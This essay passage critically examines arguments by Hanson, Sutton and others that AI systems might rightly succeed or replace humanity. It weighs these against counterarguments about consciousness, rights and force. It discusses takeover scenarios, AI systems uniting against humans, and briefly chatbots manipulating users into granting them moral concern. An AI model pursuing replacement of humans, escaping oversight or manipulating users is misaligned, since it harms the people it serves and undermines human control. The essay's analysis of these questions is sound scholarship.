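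Human children start with a human brain, which limits how much their values can vary. Nearly all of them come to love someone, fear pain and care what others think of them. In the comments on the forum post, one reader contrasts ordinary quarrels between generations, such as which god to worship, with a decision to turn the Earth and everyone on it into computing hardware. In his comparison with space, Hanson calls human minds one kind in a vast range and expects AI systems to create far more spectacular kinds. The further AI systems spread through that range, the less reason there is to expect them to share our love of music or respect for law.

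### The argument from changing values

Hanson has another argument for accepting replacement, which doesn't require AI systems to resemble us. Foragers would have disliked much about the way farmers lived, and farmers would dislike much about us. Yet most people today are glad that neither group stopped the changes that followed. Hanson concludes that we should expect to dislike our successors' values and let them replace us anyway.

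Hanson's reprinted comment replied to Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who had argued that advanced AI might destroy what people value unless its makers programmed it to preserve those things. He answered that the danger has little to do with AI, because human power has grown at an accelerating rate and values have changed faster whenever power grew faster. Since lives have not become shorter, he argued, old people increasingly live among younger, more powerful people whose values they dislike. In *AI is Acceleration* he adds that ancestors made great sacrifices for their descendants even though descendants have always changed their values against their ancestors' wishes and eventually become able to win most conflicts with them.

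Hanson's growth figures suggest how much faster values would change if they kept pace with world output. At the farming era's doubling time of 909 years, output grew by about 5% in a life of 60 years. At a doubling time of 15 years, it grows 16-fold. If it doubled every month, it would grow 16-fold in four months, and people would face a modern lifetime's worth of moral change three times a year. Nobody has shown that values follow output so closely, but the calculation shows a difference that Hanson doesn't discuss. The change to farming in the Fertile Crescent took some 140 generations, so each generation could raise its children in a world much like its own, whereas people who objected to the change to AI would still be alive when it was complete.

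Hanson calls those who would prevent such change "value totalitarians". They would have to stop every team that might build AI with the wrong values. He is rightly wary of the power this would require, but admits the option deserves consideration.

### Asking the winners

We approve of farming and industry partly because they made us who we are. Carlsmith points out that almost anyone would approve of the process that gave them their values. If we brought about a future full of creatures devoted to maximising suffering, they too would be glad that nobody had stopped us, but their approval would not be evidence that we had done well.

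He proposes asking instead what people of the past would think if they fully understood how things turned out. Aristotle, for example, defended slavery. If a patient explanation could bring him to see that it was wrong, then successfully preserving Greek values would have been a mistake by his own standards, and we can approve of the change on his behalf as well as our own.

Hanson can't easily use this defence, because he thinks reasoning has had little to do with how values changed, and that competition, chance and new technology mattered more. Carlsmith concludes that if the Greeks would be horrified by us even after full reflection, and we should copy their restraint, then we should expect to be horrified by our own successors after full reflection. It is hard to see why that would be good. But Carlsmith suspects that the Greeks and the foragers would be less horrified than Hanson supposes.

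Not everyone alive today approves of past transitions. The Lakota still want the Black Hills back, and many Aboriginal Australians regret what happened after 1788. The early modern humans of Ranis left no descendants who could judge what happened to them. Hanson's appeal to what "we" think of past transitions leaves out the people who would be the best witnesses against them.

Carlsmith shares some of Hanson's unease about controlling what future people value, but he distinguishes choosing which minds to create from tampering with minds that already exist. In his example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only to make paperclips. Someone who diverts it to a button that creates Bill, who cares about moral duties, has not brainwashed Sally. Developers can't avoid such a choice, because they shape an AI's values even when they make no effort to. They can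 also leave room for today's moral opinions to improve.

### Human minds in every past case

Past changes in values all took place in human beings. A forager who visited a modern city would find most of it baffling, but would recognise a couple with a baby, a funeral or two people sharing a joke. That is part of why we can trust that something worthwhile survived. In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel holds that the moral worth of a future depends on whether we can recognise it as human. He treats this as an axiom, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts it, and it might lead us to condemn a society of kind and thoughtful beings merely for being unfamiliar. It seems right to conclude, more modestly, that our good experience with changes in human culture is weak evidence about replacing human minds with a different kind.

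The risk to consciousness is the clearest difference between AI and earlier transitions. Hanson argues in his post on acceleration that we know very little about which physical systems are conscious, so every change to our food, tools or bodies has carried some risk of ending consciousness, and AI only adds to that risk. But nobody had a serious reason to think that taking up farming would end consciousness, since farmers had the same kind of brain as foragers. AI systems have nothing like a human brain, and a world of highly capable machines that felt nothing would be a kind of loss that no earlier transition threatened.

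### Sutton's welcome

Sutton is more enthusiastic about the subject than Hanson. He told Patel that people have tried for thousands of years to understand how they think, and that succeeding would be a triumph for science and the humanities. He also takes what he calls the point of view of the universe, saying that stars, planets and life each began a great stage in its history and that designed intelligence will begin the fourth. People can have intelligent children without knowing how intelligence works, but designers who understood it could change it deliberately. He says we can choose whether to regard AI systems as offspring to be proud of or as something horrifying.

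The rise of AI could be an important stage without being a good one, and how we choose to feel about AI systems doesn't change what they do. Patel pointed out that Nazis were human too, so kinship alone wouldn't make anyone comfortable with giving them power. Sutton replied that people who think the present world is good will be suspicious of change, but he thinks it is pretty bad. Patel answered that many Russians in the early 1900s wanted change, and would have been wise to ask what kind before supporting the Bolsheviks.

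Sutton then warned against entitlement, the feeling that because "we are here first" things should always go well for us. He asked how much control one species on one planet should have over the future, and advised people to concentrate on their families and their own goals because, he said, attempts to steer everyone's future lead to conflict. There is some sense in this, since people who try to fix the values of all later generations would need frightening powers.

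But the advice applies equally to those who build AI, since a company that tries to create superhuman minds influences the global future as much as anyone who tries to stop it. Being first is also a more respectable claim than Sutton allows, and Aboriginal land rights in Australia now rest partly on it. Wanting to keep one's home and life is a much smaller demand than wanting to rule forever.

Near the end of the interview, Sutton accepted that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. This is hard to reconcile with his forecast, because if succession is inevitable, it will happen even if most people refuse. A family that chose not to use AI would still have to live in a world where humans were no longer in charge.

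### Replacement by force

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander takes seriously the possibility of a good successor to humanity. He starts with a quarrel at Elon Musk's 2015 birthday party, where the Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life. Alexander can imagine siding with Page if AI systems with recognisable hopes settle the galaxy, argue about politics and remember humans fondly, and with Musk if an unconscious machine kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. He expects something between these two outcomes.

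He would want to know whether the successors were conscious, whether they were distinct individuals or more like a hive mind, and whether they cared about art, science and philosophy. Even an AI whose only goal was making paperclips would study physics, because it is useful. Music might not survive if people enjoy it only because of an accident in how the human brain developed. These questions concern what would make the successors' lives worth having, which Hanson's test of descent does not cover.

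To consider whether AI systems that met all these criteria would be justified in replacing us, Alexander imagines an alien fleet coming to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious individuals, more advanced than we are. He bets that even Page would want humanity to fight back, and doesn't think this makes anyone a bigot, any more than Native Americans were racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. People have rights to life, liberty and property, even when the culture threatening them is superior.

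Hanson could answer that AI systems, unlike the aliens, would be family, but his own comparison with space suggests why this doesn't help. Suppose the fleet carries the great-grandchildren of people who left Earth, and they have come to kill everyone still here. They would be our descendants in every sense, including genetically, and we would still be right to stop them. Descent might justify letting heirs grow richer and more important than their parents, but it can't justify murder or theft.

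Alexander concludes that he could most readily accept successors who didn't want to replace humans by force, but that such AI won't appear by default. His conclusion doesn't rule out a peaceful replacement, in which people gradually have fewer children or hand over more decisions, and his questions about consciousness and individuality matter most in that case. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel suggests in *Humble Superintelligence* (2026) that superintelligent AI might preserve much of what is worth preserving in humanity and be our "worthy descendants". He still sees a significant chance that it would cause human extinction, and wants designers to make it humble and cautious.

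### Why the idea appeals

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Jan Kulveit, the lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, asks why these arguments spread, leaving aside whether they are true. He starts with people who develop AI and are uncomfortable because they know the case that it could be disastrous. They want to think of themselves as good, to be on the winning side and to believe that progress helps people. They also face the sad and frightening prospect of becoming obsolete. He argues that a story in which AI systems are our children and their rise is destined relieves all of this discomfort and casts the developers as heroes.

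Kulveit expects such stories to emerge without anyone planning them, as people recombine familiar ideas and repeat the versions that make them feel better. These ideas include disgust at human cruelty, the campaign against discrimination based on species, and the belief that history has a direction. AI systems may spread the ideas too, since a chatbot that persuades users it deserves moral concern may get more of their time and money.

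This is a believable account of the appeal, and it predicts that the belief should be most common among people closest to advanced AI. Kulveit supports it by quoting prominent figures, including Moravec and Sutton, but the quotations show only that people hold these ideas, not why. The motive behind a belief also can't make it false. Opponents of succession have motives of their own, since it is comforting to think that humans are irreplaceable.

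He does believe that successionism is false and dangerous, and his direct arguments are better evidence for that. He argues that its defenders often show that some kind of succession might someday be good, then write as though the kind we would get by default were good. He also argues that people could first become much wiser, individually and collectively, and decide later. Waiting leaves the option open, whereas a replacement could destroy things we don't yet understand and could not restore. Delay has drawbacks too, but Hanson and Sutton give no reason in their arguments why the handover has to happen soon.

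### Children or barbarians

Hanson also explains his opponents' views psychologically. In *Beware Othering AIs*, published on 25 September 2026, he argues that people are treating AI systems as they have often treated foreigners, as clever barbarians who must be enslaved before they kill us. He says that culture is what makes humans civilised, and that we are giving AI systems our culture. In his view, they may need discipline while immature but can eventually be free. He recalls that Americans defended slavery by claiming that freed slaves would kill everyone, and warns that people treated as barbarians may start to behave like them.

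The slaveholders were wrong about other human beings, whose minds they had every opportunity to know. Carlsmith grants that fear of difference has a terrible history, but adds that some differences justify fear. If Bob likes to murder people, for example, it is reasonable to want to keep him from power. Carlsmith also notes that many of the people most worried about AI care about the welfare of conscious machines, so prejudice against silicon doesn't explain their view.

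The comparison with children also leaves out the decision to have them. Hughes (2026), in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, revives the bioethicist Nick Agar's point that we have no obligation to create beings who will replace or govern us. Hughes favours the gradual, democratic enhancement of human beings, but wants a strict "immigration policy" for machine minds. If conscious AI systems already exist, we may owe them a good deal, but we don't owe it to possible future systems to build them.

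Hanson makes an important concession in his latest version. He would discipline AI systems now and give them freedom later, so somebody has to judge when they have learned enough. Patel had similarly suggested to Sutton that parents shouldn't plan their children's careers but do try to make them honest and unwilling to do harm.

A reader of Hanson's post objected that human children can't become unimaginably smarter than their parents. A reader of Carlsmith's essay argued that AI systems may have no more reason to unite against humans than clever people have to unite against everyone else. Another reader answered that if none of the systems cared about people, divisions among them might make little difference to us. People who freed AI systems too early would need some of the other AI systems to take their side, whereas parents who trust a child too early can still rely on the police and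 the neighbours.
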